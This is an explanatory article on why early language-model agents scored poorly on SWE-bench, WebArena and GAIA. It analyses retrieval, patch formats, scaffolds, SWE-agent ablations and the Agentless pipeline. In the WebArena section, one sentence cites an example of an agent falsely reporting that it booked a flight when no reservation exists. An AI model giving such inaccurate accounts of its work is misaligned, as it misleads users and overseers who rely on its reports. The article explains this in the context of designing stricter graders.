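# Why Language-Model Agents Scored Near Zero on the First Agent Benchmarks of 2023

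## What the first agent benchmarks tested and what they reported

A language-model agent is a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, run in a loop where it takes actions on a computer, sees the results and acts again. In 2023 several research groups published benchmarks for this kind of work, each a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Three became standard references. SWE-bench contains bug reports and feature requests from real software projects, WebArena contains errands to complete on working copies of websites, and GAIA contains questions that most people could answer with a browser and enough time. The best systems of that year solved about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, 14% in WebArena and 15% in GAIA. People scored 78% on WebArena and 92% on GAIA.

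The numbers looked odd at the time, because models of the same generation were passing professional exams.

### Agents and scaffolds

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to turn its output into actions such as opening a file or clicking a link. This software is called a scaffold, or sometimes a harness. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes a simple one. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt containing a goal, such as "Set up a Bitcoin wallet", and a description of the actions it can take. The model writes out some reasoning and then an action, such as a terminal command. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it on a virtual machine, and appends the command and its result to the prompt. The model then uses the longer prompt to produce its next action, and the cycle repeats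 until the model returns an answer or the run hits a stopping rule. The full record of observations and actions is called the trajectory.

In this design, the prompt is the model's main record of what it has done so far. The context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), limits the prompt's length. The simplest scaffold that Kinniment and colleagues built dropped the earliest actions once the prompt grew too long, and it saved long outputs to a file instead of showing them in full. Different choices would have produced a different, possibly better, agent with the same model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, likewise says in its guide to testing agents that the test covers "the harness and the model working together".

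### Why exam scores were no longer enough

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says it scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, which put it in the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile. GPT-4's reported percentile was probably too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that placed the model at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July, which is still good, and showed weaker results on the written parts than on multiple choice.

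Other exam-style tests also left little room for improvement. MMLU has more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to the natural sciences. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) note in *GAIA* that GPT-4 got 86.4% of them right, compared with 34.5% for people without specialist knowledge and an estimated 89.8% for experts. They suspected that part of the progress on such tests came from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI had checked its exam results for contamination. If the model had seen some of an exam's problems in training, the company ran the exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

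Contamination aside, an exam question is an unusual task because everything the model needs is either on the page or already learned, only one answer is required, and nothing the model writes changes what it sees next. With multiple choice, a model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Mialon and colleagues argued that the usual response of looking for questions that people find ever harder had stopped making sense, since tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for recent models. They wanted tasks that are simple to understand but take a long series of correct steps, with a result that is easy to check. They compared this to proof of work in cryptography, where a computer must do a lot of work to find an answer that can be verified quickly.

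Kinniment and colleagues worked at ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models for dangerous abilities, and they wanted to know whether an agent could earn money, copy itself to new machines and cope with obstacles on the way. Short, self-contained questions are a poor test of that, so the group wrote twelve open-ended tasks, from searching a filesystem for a password to carrying out a phishing attack. AutoGPT and similar programs, which let a model pursue a goal on its own, had also drawn a great deal of public interest, but researchers had no standard way to measure how well they worked. To provide one, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight interactive environments, including a Linux terminal, a database and a card game. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, but its test used saved snapshots of the pages, so a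 model had to predict the next click without seeing where its own clicks would lead.

### SWE-bench: repairing real software

SWE-bench appeared in October 2023. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers keep and discuss their code. Users open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Each SWE-bench task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it. The model starts with the code as it stood before the fix and has to produce a patch, a text file in a strict format that says which lines to remove and which to add.

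The pull request also contains the tests that SWE-bench uses for grading, which the model never sees. Developers who fix a bug usually write tests for it, short programs that run the code and compare the result with the correct one. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the real fix is in place. The model resolves the issue only if its patch applies, those tests pass, and the tests that passed before still pass. The resolve rate is the share of issues the model resolves, with no partial credit.

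One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from comments in code. A user had reported that a Sphinx extension formatted a heading called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a particular setting was on. SWE-Llama, an open model that the benchmark's builders had trained further for such tasks, received the report and the file that needed changing, about 21,000 tokens of text. It changed the right function, but the new code behaved as if the setting were always on, whereas the developers' fix checked the setting first. The patch failed a hidden test that ran the code with the setting off. Although the patch was nearly right, it scored the same as no patch at all. SWE-Llama could not run the code to notice the mistake.

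The headline score of 1.96%, or about 45 of 2,294 issues, came from a one-pass setup. A keyword-matching method called BM25 retrieval picked the files that shared the most distinctive words with the issue, and the model read them once and wrote a patch. No model in the 2023 experiments could run code or open other files if the search had picked the wrong ones.

Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, got this score, and GPT-4 did worse. Neither was working as an agent, so the lowest and most quoted of the three scores does not strictly measure agents. SWE-bench presented the result as a baseline from the simplest approach and invited others to try agents and tools on the same issues. It also tested the models with "oracle retrieval", which gave them exactly the files that the real fix had edited. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of the issues that way, so finding the right files mattered, but most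 of the failures remained.

### WebArena: errands on copied websites

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena* to test agents in the full sense. They sorted about 200 examples from their own browser histories into types and set up a working site for each of the four most common: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code, and the back office of a web store. They added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, and reference material that included a copy of the English Wikipedia. The sites run on open-source software and hold data sampled from real ones. Researchers host them on their own machines and can reset them to exactly the same state before every run. It is hard to compare two agents fairly on live websites, which change from week to week and try to keep bots out.

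The benchmark has 812 tasks, which the researchers made by filling in 241 templates, such as "create a (site) account identical to my (other site) one". Each template gives 3.3 tasks on average. Some tasks require an answer in words, some require the agent to reach a particular page, and others require it to change something, such as deleting a review or placing an order.

Zhou and colleagues describe the interaction as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step with incomplete information. At step *t*, the website has a full state *s*ₜ, including its databases. The agent sees only an observation *o*ₜ, such as the page currently open, and chooses an action *a*ₜ. The website's software determines the next state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). A reward function *r*(**a**, **s**) uses the whole sequence of actions and states to evaluate whether the agent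 reached the goal. In this notation, a one-pass setup is a run with one observation and one action.

In the main experiments, the model received each page as an accessibility tree, a compact text outline that lists the page's links, buttons and fields, each with a number. To press "Add to Cart", the model would write "click" and the button's number. It could also type, hover, press keys, switch tabs and go to a web address.

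One of the tasks is to post the question "whether I need a car in NYC" on the forum. The agent has to find a suitable section, open the form, write the post and submit it. A small program then fetches the newest post and checks that its address belongs to the New York section and its text contains the question. The agent's route does not affect the result. This test is stricter than reading the agent's closing message, which can be false. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

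For tasks with a text answer, the grader compares the answer with a reference. Some answers must match the reference exactly, such as the name of the customer who has cancelled the most orders, while others only need to contain certain words. Where the wording could vary a lot, as in a comparison of walking and driving times, another language model judges whether the answer means the same as the reference. A few tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, an agent asked to find the shop's phone number should reply that it is not available, because the shop's website does not give one.

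The best agent used GPT-4 and a prompt that had the model write out its reasoning before each action. It completed 14.41% of the tasks, or 117 of the 812. The human success rate was 78.24%.

### GAIA: short answers that take many steps

GAIA, from November 2023, is a set of 466 questions with no environment of its own. A system gets a question, sometimes with a file such as a spreadsheet or a photograph, and has to return a number, a few words or a short list. It may use any tools it has. The grader compares only the final answer with the correct one, allowing for small differences in format. Mialon and colleagues wrote the first questions themselves, and paid annotators wrote more on the same pattern. Each question had to have only one correct answer, which could not change over time or appear on the internet in plain text. The team published 166 questions with their answers and kept back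 the answers to the other 300 for a public leaderboard.

One question asks for the actual enrollment of a clinical trial on *H. pylori* (a stomach bacterium) in acne patients, from January to May 2018, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The answer is 90. The annotator who recorded a solution searched for the NIH, opened its site, searched for the trial, switched to the clinical-trial results, picked the right one, checked the dates, opened a table view and scrolled to the number. These eight steps took eight minutes and required no medical knowledge.

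The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions should need at most one tool and no more than five steps, Level 2 questions several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions any number of tools and steps. These boundaries are loose, and the acne question counts as Level 1 even though it takes eight steps. To answer one Level 3 question, an agent has to start from a NASA photograph of two astronauts, identify the astronaut group of the one who looks smaller, and find which member of that group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes, leaving out members who never flew.

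On GAIA, GPT-4 did best with plugins, which were ChatGPT add-ons for browsing, reading files or running code. A person chose the plugins for each question. GPT-4 answered 30.3% of the Level 1 questions, 9.7% of Level 2 and none of Level 3, while human annotators scored 94%, 92% and 87%. The overall score of 15% is an average weighted by the number of questions at each level (146, 245 and 75), so it depends on how many hard questions the researchers included. About two thirds of the correct answers came from Level 1.

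### The scores, and which version they come from

| Benchmark | First published | Best system | Score | Human figure | Could the system interact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023 | GPT-4, reasoning before each action | 14.41% (10.59% in the first version) | 78.24% | Yes, with live copies of websites |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | Claude 2, with files from BM25 retrieval | 1.96% | None | No, one pass |
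| GAIA | November 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 15% | 92% | Yes, through the plugins |

WebArena reported a GPT-4 score of 10.59% in the first version of the paper and 14.41% in the current one. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (October 2023), a survey, gives the earlier figure. Both figures are still cited, often without a date. At least part of the difference seems to come from the prompt. In the current version, GPT-4 scored 11.70% when its instructions mentioned that some tasks might be impossible, and 14.41% when they did not. The model that grades loosely worded answers also changed, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It is hard to tell from the totals how much each change contributed.

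The SWE-bench paper has also grown since October 2023 and now includes models from 2024, so the best score in its current results table is not the best score for 2023. The original headline figure was 1.96%.

The scores are hard to read as facts about a model alone, though this does not make them wrong. GPT-4's result on WebArena moved by almost three percentage points because of a hint in the prompt, and Claude 2's result on SWE-bench more than doubled when it received the right files. Each score depends on the model, the setup, the tasks and the grader, and a weakness in any of them can push it towards zero. An attempt counts as a failure whether the model could not find a bug, never received the file containing it, or fixed it in a way that the tests reject. The question is how much of the failure in 2023 came from the models and how much from the setups, tasks and graders. SWE-bench is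 a good place to start because its one-pass setup left the model little room to recover from a mistake.

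## Fixing a bug in one pass: finding the code and writing the patch

In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues also ran the one-pass test under several easier conditions. The results give a rough idea of how many of the failures behind the 1.96% score came from missing files, how many from malformed patches and how many from wrong fixes.

### What the model saw

The prompt began with a note that the model would get part of a codebase and an issue to resolve. The issue followed, then the project's README file and the selected code, with markers showing where each file started and ended. The prompt then gave an example patch for unrelated code and a request for a single patch in the same format. Jimenez and colleagues found that slightly longer or shorter instructions made little overall difference. Because running the models was expensive, they generated only one patch per issue,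 using the model's most likely token at every step.

The search was necessary because the codebases were far too big for the prompt. The average codebase had 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. The prompt for the Sphinx issue had 1,558 lines and 20,882 tokens, or about 13 tokens per line. At that rate, an average codebase would be almost six million tokens. Claude 2 could accept 100,000 tokens, GPT-4 about 33,000 and ChatGPT-3.5 about 16,000, so less than 2% of the code would fit even in Claude 2's prompt. The real fixes changed an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files.

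### What the keyword search found

BM25 gives every file in the codebase a score for how well it matches the issue:

score(*q*, *d*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f*(*t*, *d*) × (*k* + 1) / [*f*(*t*, *d*) + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × |*d*| / *L*)]

The sum runs over the words *t* in the issue *q*. Here *f*(*t*, *d*) is the number of times the word occurs in file *d*, and IDF(*t*) is a weight that is large for words that few files contain. The name of an unusual function therefore affects the score a lot, while a word like "return" barely affects it. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and the constant *k* controls how quickly these additions shrink. The constant *b* controls how much the formula lowers the score of a file whose length |*d*| is above the average length *L*.

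Jimenez and colleagues added each file's path to its text so that a file name in the issue would count as a match. They then put as many of the best-matching files into the prompt as would fit under a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens. The method matches words without using their meaning. Users often describe a symptom, and the code that causes it may share few distinctive words with their description.

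| Limit on retrieved text | Average share of needed files found | Issues with all needed files | Issues with no needed file | Claude 2 resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 tokens | 29.6% | 26.1% | 65.2% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 tokens | 44.4% | 39.8% | 48.7% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 tokens | 51.1% | 45.9% | 41.6% | 1.22% |

A "needed" file is one that the real fix edited. At 27,000 tokens, the search found no needed files for almost half the issues. The paper's text gives the figure as over half, but its table implies 48.7%. In those cases the model had to patch code it could not see, unless a fix elsewhere would also have worked.

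Raising the limit to 50,000 tokens included more of the right files, but Claude 2 resolved fewer issues, about 28 instead of 45. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the models were bad at finding the faulty code among so much text. Both sizes of SWE-Llama fell from 0.70% to zero as the limit rose, but they are a special case because their training prompts had contained only files that needed editing, so they had learned to edit every file in the prompt.

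BM25 may also have been a poor choice of search method. Jimenez and colleagues rejected dense retrieval, which compares texts by meaning instead of shared words, because they thought it ill-suited to long code files and questions in ordinary English. *PatchRecall* (2026) tested both methods on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that human reviewers had checked. A general-purpose dense model found more of the needed files than BM25 did, however many files each was allowed to return. Some developers used neither method. The coding assistant Aider used a map of the codebase to work out which files to edit, which its website (2024) calls "the crucial first step" in a SWE-bench problem.

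### Giving the model the right code

Oracle retrieval shows roughly how much a perfect search could have achieved: 4.8% for Claude 2, or 110 issues.

Missing files can account for most of the gap between Claude 2's scores of 4.8% and 1.96%. At the 13,000-token limit, BM25 supplied all the needed files for 26.1% of issues. If Claude 2 had resolved 4.8% of those and none of the rest, it would have scored about 1.3%. It did somewhat better, perhaps because the code is easier both to find and to fix when the issue names the faulty function. At 50,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 2.2%, but Claude 2 scored 1.22%, so the extra text seems to have hurt more than the extra files helped.

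Jimenez and colleagues then trimmed the oracle files to the lines that the real fix changed and 15 lines on either side, and Claude 2's score rose to 5.9%. This suggests that irrelevant code had got in the way. Claude 2 also did worse on longer prompts in the ordinary runs, but that is weaker evidence because issues in big files may simply be harder, whereas the trimmed condition uses the same issues with less text. Trimming also gave the model a big hint by showing almost exactly where the change belonged, and even with that hint Claude 2 failed on 94% of the issues.

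Neither condition is perfect information. A fix sometimes depends on how other files use the code, and the oracle prompt leaves those files out.

To save money, Jimenez and colleagues ran GPT-4 on a random quarter of the benchmark, 574 issues, with both BM25 and oracle retrieval. It resolved none with BM25 and ten (1.74%) with the oracle files. On the same issues, Claude 2 resolved 2.27% with BM25 and 4.01% with the oracle files. With trimmed files, GPT-4 resolved 3.4%, but on the full benchmark. The paper's text describes this as a rise from 1.3%, which does not match the 1.74% in its tables, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

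Part of the gain probably came from GPT-4 being able to attempt more issues. The full oracle files fit into its context window for only 84% of issues, and into ChatGPT-3.5's for 58%. GPT-4 produced patches for 472 of its 574 issues, and the rest counted as failures. After the researchers trimmed the files, it produced patches for 97% of the issues in the whole benchmark.

### Writing a patch that applies

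People rarely write patches by hand, because software can compute them by comparing the old and new versions of a file. The 2023 models had to write them directly. The standard format, called a unified diff, divides the changes into blocks. Each block opens with a line such as `@@ -684,7 +684,9 @@`, which means that seven lines of the old file, starting at line 684, become nine lines in the new one. The rest of the block contains a few unchanged lines for context, lines to remove, which start with a minus sign, and lines to add, which start with a plus sign. The model has to copy the old lines exactly, and it has to give the line counts before it writes the lines.

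With BM25 retrieval, Claude 2 produced a patch that applied for 29.9% of issues and GPT-4 for 4.5%. With the oracle files, the rates were 47.0% and 13.2%. The paper also gives higher rates, apparently because they include malformed patches that a program repaired automatically. With these included, the oracle-file rates were 62.8% for Claude 2 and 34.0% for GPT-4. About two thirds of the GPT-4 patches that applied had needed a repair, compared with a quarter of Claude 2's. SWE-Llama, which was trained on thousands of real patches, was slightly better than Claude 2 at producing patches that applied, although it was a much weaker model overall.

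A model that writes a malformed patch may have understood the bug and miscounted some lines, or it may have been guessing at code it had never seen. To separate these explanations, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025), in *Diff-XYZ*, gave models both the old and new versions of a file and asked only for the diff between them. They used 1,000 real edits, and the models did not have to find or fix anything. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, wrote a diff that applied 58% of the time when the prompt explained the format and 53% when it did not. The test was lenient because it ignored line numbers wherever it could apply the diff without them.

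The same study compared several formats and checked whether GPT-4o's diff turned the old file into exactly the new one. It did in 41% of cases with the unified format and in 73% with a search-and-replace format, in which the model quotes a passage and writes its replacement. So even a model that already has the answer can fail to write it as a correct diff. If the 2023 models were no better at this than GPT-4o, they may have lost around half of their correct fixes to errors in writing the unified format.

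Software that tolerates errors in a diff only partly solves the problem. *SWT-Bench* (2024) asked models to write tests that reproduce a reported bug, and its software matched each diff to the best-fitting part of the code. GPT-4 still succeeded in only 48% of cases. The researchers switched to a format in which the model inserts or replaces whole functions. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that models get line numbers wrong even when every input line is numbered, and that they do far better when they write the complete code.

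Jimenez and colleagues had also tried that, with the opposite result. When Claude 2 rewrote whole files from the oracle condition, it resolved 2.2% of issues, compared with 4.8% when it wrote patches. The files' length does not seem to be the whole reason, because the figures were 3.9% and 7.8% on the half of the issues with the shortest prompts. But even those files may have been long compared with the code in the later study, and a model that rewrites a file to change a few lines has to copy all the others correctly. The comparison does not show whether a format like search-and-replace would have been better than both whole files and patches.

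The patches that applied were shorter than the real fixes. Claude 2's averaged 19.6 lines, including context, while the real fixes for the same issues averaged 44.1. SWE-Llama's were also less than half as long as the real fixes, GPT-4's were about 60% as long, and ChatGPT-3.5's were about 75% as long. Almost all the applied patches changed a single file.

A short patch can be good. One issue concerned a stray space at the end of a line printed by xarray, a data library, and SWE-Llama deleted the space exactly as the developers had. Developers also tend to tidy the surrounding code or prevent related problems, which makes their fixes longer than the issue requires.

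The average is short partly because it counts only the patches that applied. Patches by the larger SWE-Llama model averaged 68.9 lines, but those that applied averaged only 17.6, since a long patch has more places for a formatting mistake.

### If every patch had applied

In a later edition of the SWE-bench paper, GPT-4 Turbo with BM25 files produced a patch that applied for 26.9% of issues and resolved 1.31% of them. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 4.9%, so about one in twenty of the patches that applied resolved the issue.

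With a perfect format, GPT-4 Turbo would have scored *R* + (1 − *A*) × *q*, where *q* is the share of the patches that failed to apply that would otherwise have worked. Nobody measured *q*. The figure of 4.9% assumes that these patches were as good as the ones that applied. It is not an upper limit, because the score would have been 74% if every one of them had contained a correct fix.

The patches that failed to apply were probably worse than those that applied. For the issues where Claude 2's oracle patch applied, the real fix averaged 44 lines, compared with 62 for all the issues it attempted, so the failed patches tended to be for issues that needed longer fixes. However, the format may have made the fixes themselves worse, for instance by taking up effort that could have gone into the bug, and the calculation doesn't account for that. On balance, 4.9% seems a reasonable guess for GPT-4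 Turbo. The equivalent for Claude 2 with the oracle files is 8% to 10%, depending on whether repaired patches count.

The test results also suggest that formatting problems hid few good fixes. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's oracle patches that applied. Of these, 110 resolved the issue, 26 fixed it but broke something else, and 35 passed some of the tests for the issue. The remaining 907, or 84%, passed none of those tests, so partial credit would not have changed the results much. Almost half of the 907 also broke code that had worked before.

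In the Sphinx issue, everything went right until SWE-Llama wrote the fix. It edited the right function but mishandled the setting. The user had pointed to the code they suspected, and the prompt already contained the correct logic in a similar function for ordinary parameters. The developers copied that logic, but SWE-Llama wrote code only for the case the user reported.

Claude 2 made a similar mistake with astropy, an astronomy library. A user had reported that it rejected data files with lower-case commands, such as "read serr 1 2", although the format allows either case. Claude 2 found the pattern that recognised "READ SERR" and rewrote it in lower case. The program then no longer accepted upper-case commands, and the patch failed the existing tests as well as the new one. The developers' fix made the program ignore case. An agent that could run the existing tests might have noticed the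 problem.

Jimenez and colleagues found that many of the model-written patches they read solved the problem exactly as the user had stated it, with basic code that made little use of what the codebase already offered.

### Later models in the same position

Some much stronger models have since done hardly better than Claude 2 in one-pass tests. Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, gave models 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, each with every file needed and enough other code to fill 64,000 tokens. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, resolved 7%, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, resolved none. Many of the patches had wrong line numbers or tried to change files that did not exist. As an agent, GPT-5-nano resolved 31% of 100 issues from the same set, mostly with less than 30,000 tokens in its context. But an agent can also run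 code, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

*LongCodeBench* (2025) tested models at different context lengths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 29% of issues with 32,000 tokens of context and 3% with 256,000. GPT-4.1 resolved none at any length, which is surprising for a model of its generation. The output format may explain this, since Glukhov and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 tends to write patches in OpenAI's format unless the prompt describes the standard one.

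Formatting still causes failures with 2026 models. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) reused the BM25 and oracle conditions for 102 tasks that involve making code faster or reducing its memory use. With the oracle files, the share of patches that applied ranged from 30% to 97% across six models, and it was lower with BM25. When three of the models worked as agents, at least 90% of their patches applied.

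The most important exception is Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model with a very long context window. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) put the codebase into the model's prompt, with no tools or scaffold, and it resolved 38% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Carefully tuned agent scaffolds reached 32%. In *LongCodeBench*, the same model resolved between 1% and 6%. The two studies used different prompts and selections of issues, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. Still, the 38% result means that the lack of tools was not enough by itself to keep scores near zero.

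### How much retrieval and format can explain

Claude 2 did best with the trimmed files, resolving 5.9% of the issues. About 48% of those patches applied as written, rising to 65% after repairs. If all of them had applied, and the ones that failed to apply had resolved issues at the same rate as the rest, Claude 2 would have resolved between 9% and 12%.

Better retrieval and a better format could therefore have multiplied by about five or six the headline score that people quoted as a measure of what models could do. Around nine issues in ten would still have been unresolved, so these two problems explain only about a tenth of the failures.

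Most of the rest were patches with the wrong fix, and not all of those were necessarily the model's fault. Some of the tests reject reasonable solutions, but that cannot be the main reason, because the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5, working as an agent, at 97% on the subset that reviewers had checked. Claude 2 also had to get each fix right without running it, which programmers seldom try to do.

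## Letting the model run commands

In May 2024, seven months after SWE-bench appeared, a team that included several of its creators published *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024), which described an agent for the same issues. The team changed only the software around the model, not its weights. They used the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI had released in November 2023, only about a month after SWE-bench. In one pass, with files from BM25 retrieval, the model resolved 1.31% of the issues in SWE-bench. With SWE-agent, it resolved 12.47%, or 286 of 2,294.

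Both conditions used the same model, issues and hidden tests, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment. But the agent gained several abilities at once: it could search the code, edit files, run programs, read the errors and try again. To separate the effects of these abilities, Yang and colleagues also tested simpler setups on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes.

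### One run, command by command

SWE-agent uses the same kind of loop as Kinniment and colleagues' scaffold. At each step the model writes a short piece of reasoning, called a thought, and exactly one command. The prompt opens with instructions, documentation for the commands, a complete worked example from another issue (the "demonstration"), and the issue to be solved.

One issue concerns Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. Every web request has a method, such as GET. A program supplied the method as raw bytes, which Python writes as `b'GET'`, and the library converted this into text that still contained the b and the quotation marks. The request then failed with a "404 Not Found" error.

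The user had named the file `sessions.py`, so the model's first command was `find_file "sessions.py"`. The output listed two copies. The model reasoned that the copy in the "build" folder was probably a by-product and opened the other one. The output showed the first 100 of the file's 671 lines, which did not include the faulty code. The model then searched the file for `builtin_str`, the function that the user had blamed, and found it on lines 16 and 428. It jumped to line 428 and replaced it with four lines that turned bytes into ordinary text before calling the function.

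Next the model wrote a small script that sent a request with the method `b'GET'`. The script printed status code 200, which means the request succeeded. The model then deleted the script and submitted its work, after ten commands in all. SWE-agent produced the patch from the changed files, so the model never had to write a diff by hand, a step that had caused many of the one-pass failures.

The patch passed the hidden tests, but the model had not run its script on the old code, so it had no proof that the script could detect the bug. It also wrote its own conversion, although the library already had a function for this, whose name was visible near the top of the open file. The developers' fix used that function.

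### The purpose-built commands

The model could always use ordinary Linux commands, but Yang and colleagues added special ones because they had seen models struggle with the plain shell, the text interface where users type commands. They call the set of commands and output formats an agent-computer interface. They designed it by examining runs on a few development issues, and chose settings such as the size of the file viewer by testing them on 37 issues from the development set.

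Three search commands look for a file name, text within a file, or text within a folder. If a search finds more than 50 matches, the model gets a request for a more specific search instead of a list. A standard search tool such as `grep` can fill the prompt with irrelevant lines.

The file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, with a count of the lines above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a line. It edits by giving the first and last lines to replace and the new text, and the viewer then displays the result. In a plain shell, the model would have to rewrite the whole file or use a tool such as `sed`, which is awkward for multi-line changes and prints nothing to confirm the edit.

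Before keeping an edit to a Python file, SWE-agent runs a linter, a program that checks for mistakes such as bad indentation or undefined names. If the linter finds a new mistake, SWE-agent undoes the edit and shows the model the error, the edited code and the original code. This can block a good edit. For example, a model removing an argument from a function has to delete every use of the argument first, or make all the changes in a single edit.

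Finally, SWE-agent shortens the history in the prompt. It keeps all the thoughts and commands but only the last five outputs in full, and replaces each older output with a single line, such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)". The agent had a budget of $4 per issue, and when the money ran out, SWE-agent submitted whatever edits existed.

### How much each part added

| GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite | Resolved | Issues out of 300 |
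|---|---|---|
| One pass with BM25 files | 2.67% | 8 |
| Plain shell | 7.33% | 22 |
| Plain shell with a demonstration | 11.00% | 33 |
| SWE-agent, with a demonstration | 18.00% | 54 |

The issues in SWE-bench Lite are easier than the average issue in the full benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo's one-pass score on Lite was twice its score on the full benchmark, so the 18% on Lite is not comparable with the well-known 1.96% on the full benchmark.

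A plain shell nearly tripled the one-pass score. Yang and colleagues say that their interface added another 10.7 percentage points, but that figure compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to the shell agent without one. The difference was 7.0 points when both agents had a demonstration and 9.0 when neither did, since SWE-agent scored 16.3% without one. Either way, SWE-agent's special commands added more to the score than the plain shell had.

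The interface also helped a model it was not designed for. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, scored 3.79% on the full benchmark in one pass and 10.46% with SWE-agent.

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Score on Lite (18.0% unchanged) |
|---|---|
| No special edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
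| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All old outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
| No demonstration | 16.3% |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the agent did slightly worse than one with only the plain shell and a demonstration, so the search commands and the viewer were of little use to a model that could not reliably change the code. A search tool that showed results one at a time, as many programs for people do, was worse than none, because the model tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window. Showing whole files also hurt performance, just as irrelevant code had hurt Claude 2's in the one-pass test.

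Some of these differences are only five to nine issues, but chance variation between runs probably does not explain them, because six runs of the unchanged agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7%. The parts might have ranked differently with another model, though, because the researchers had tuned the design for GPT-4 Turbo.

A second benchmark, HumanEvalFix, has 164 Python problems, each a short piece of code with a bug, so an agent doesn't have to search for the code it needs to fix. GPT-4 had fixed 47.0% of them in earlier work, and SWE-agent, using GPT-4 Turbo, fixed 87.7%. The change of model may account for some of the gain, but its size suggests that running the code and trying again helped a lot on small problems.

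### What still went wrong

SWE-agent failed on more than four fifths of the Lite issues. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 248 failed runs into nine categories, based on each run, its patch and the developers' fix. In 52.0% of the runs, the agent changed a reasonable part of the code, but its fix was wrong or too narrow. In 23.4%, it got stuck making one faulty edit after another. The other categories, which include never finding the right file and running out of money, made up less than a quarter. The labels are approximate, since the researchers checked only 15 of them and agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of those.

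Finding the right files was still a problem, but a smaller one. Yang and colleagues scored each system on how closely the files it changed matched those the developers changed, penalising both missing and unnecessary files. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo scored 59%, and Claude 3 Opus, given files retrieved by BM25, scored 45%.

The model still had trouble writing valid code. The syntax check rejected at least one edit in 1,185 of the 2,294 runs on the full benchmark. The model's attempts at an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after the check had rejected the first try. Part of that drop is expected, because difficult edits are more likely to fail on the first try.

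More time would probably not have helped much. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while failed ones averaged 21, and 93% of the successful runs finished before reaching the spending limit. Repeated attempts were more promising. Across the six runs on Lite, the agent's average score was 17.9%, but it solved 32.7% of the issues at least once. The model could therefore solve many more issues if there were a way to pick out the successful attempts.

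### A fixed procedure that did better

The system in *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) works this way. It uses GPT-4o and takes every issue through the same stages rather than letting the model decide what to do next.

The first stage is to find the code to edit. The model picks out suspicious files from a tree of the project's folders and file names, and a search by meaning adds others. The system keeps three files and shows the model an outline of each, with only the headings of its classes and functions. The model chooses the relevant ones, reads their full code and names the places to edit. It does this last step four times because its answers vary.

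For each of the four answers, the model writes ten patches in a search-and-replace format, so there are 40 candidates per issue. The system runs the project's existing tests on them and keeps the patches that break the fewest. The model also writes tests that should reproduce the reported bug. The system chooses one that reproduces the bug on the old code and, if any patches pass that test, discards the patches that fail it. It then submits the most common remaining patch.

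Agentless resolved 32.00% of the SWE-bench Lite issues at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. SWE-agent with GPT-4o resolved 18.33% at an average of $2.53. On SWE-bench Verified, Agentless scored 38.8% and SWE-agent scored 23.2%.

| How Agentless chose among its patches | Resolved on Lite |
|---|---|
| Most common patch | 25.67% |
| Most common patch after running existing tests | 27.00% |
| Most common patch after also running model-written tests | 32.00% |

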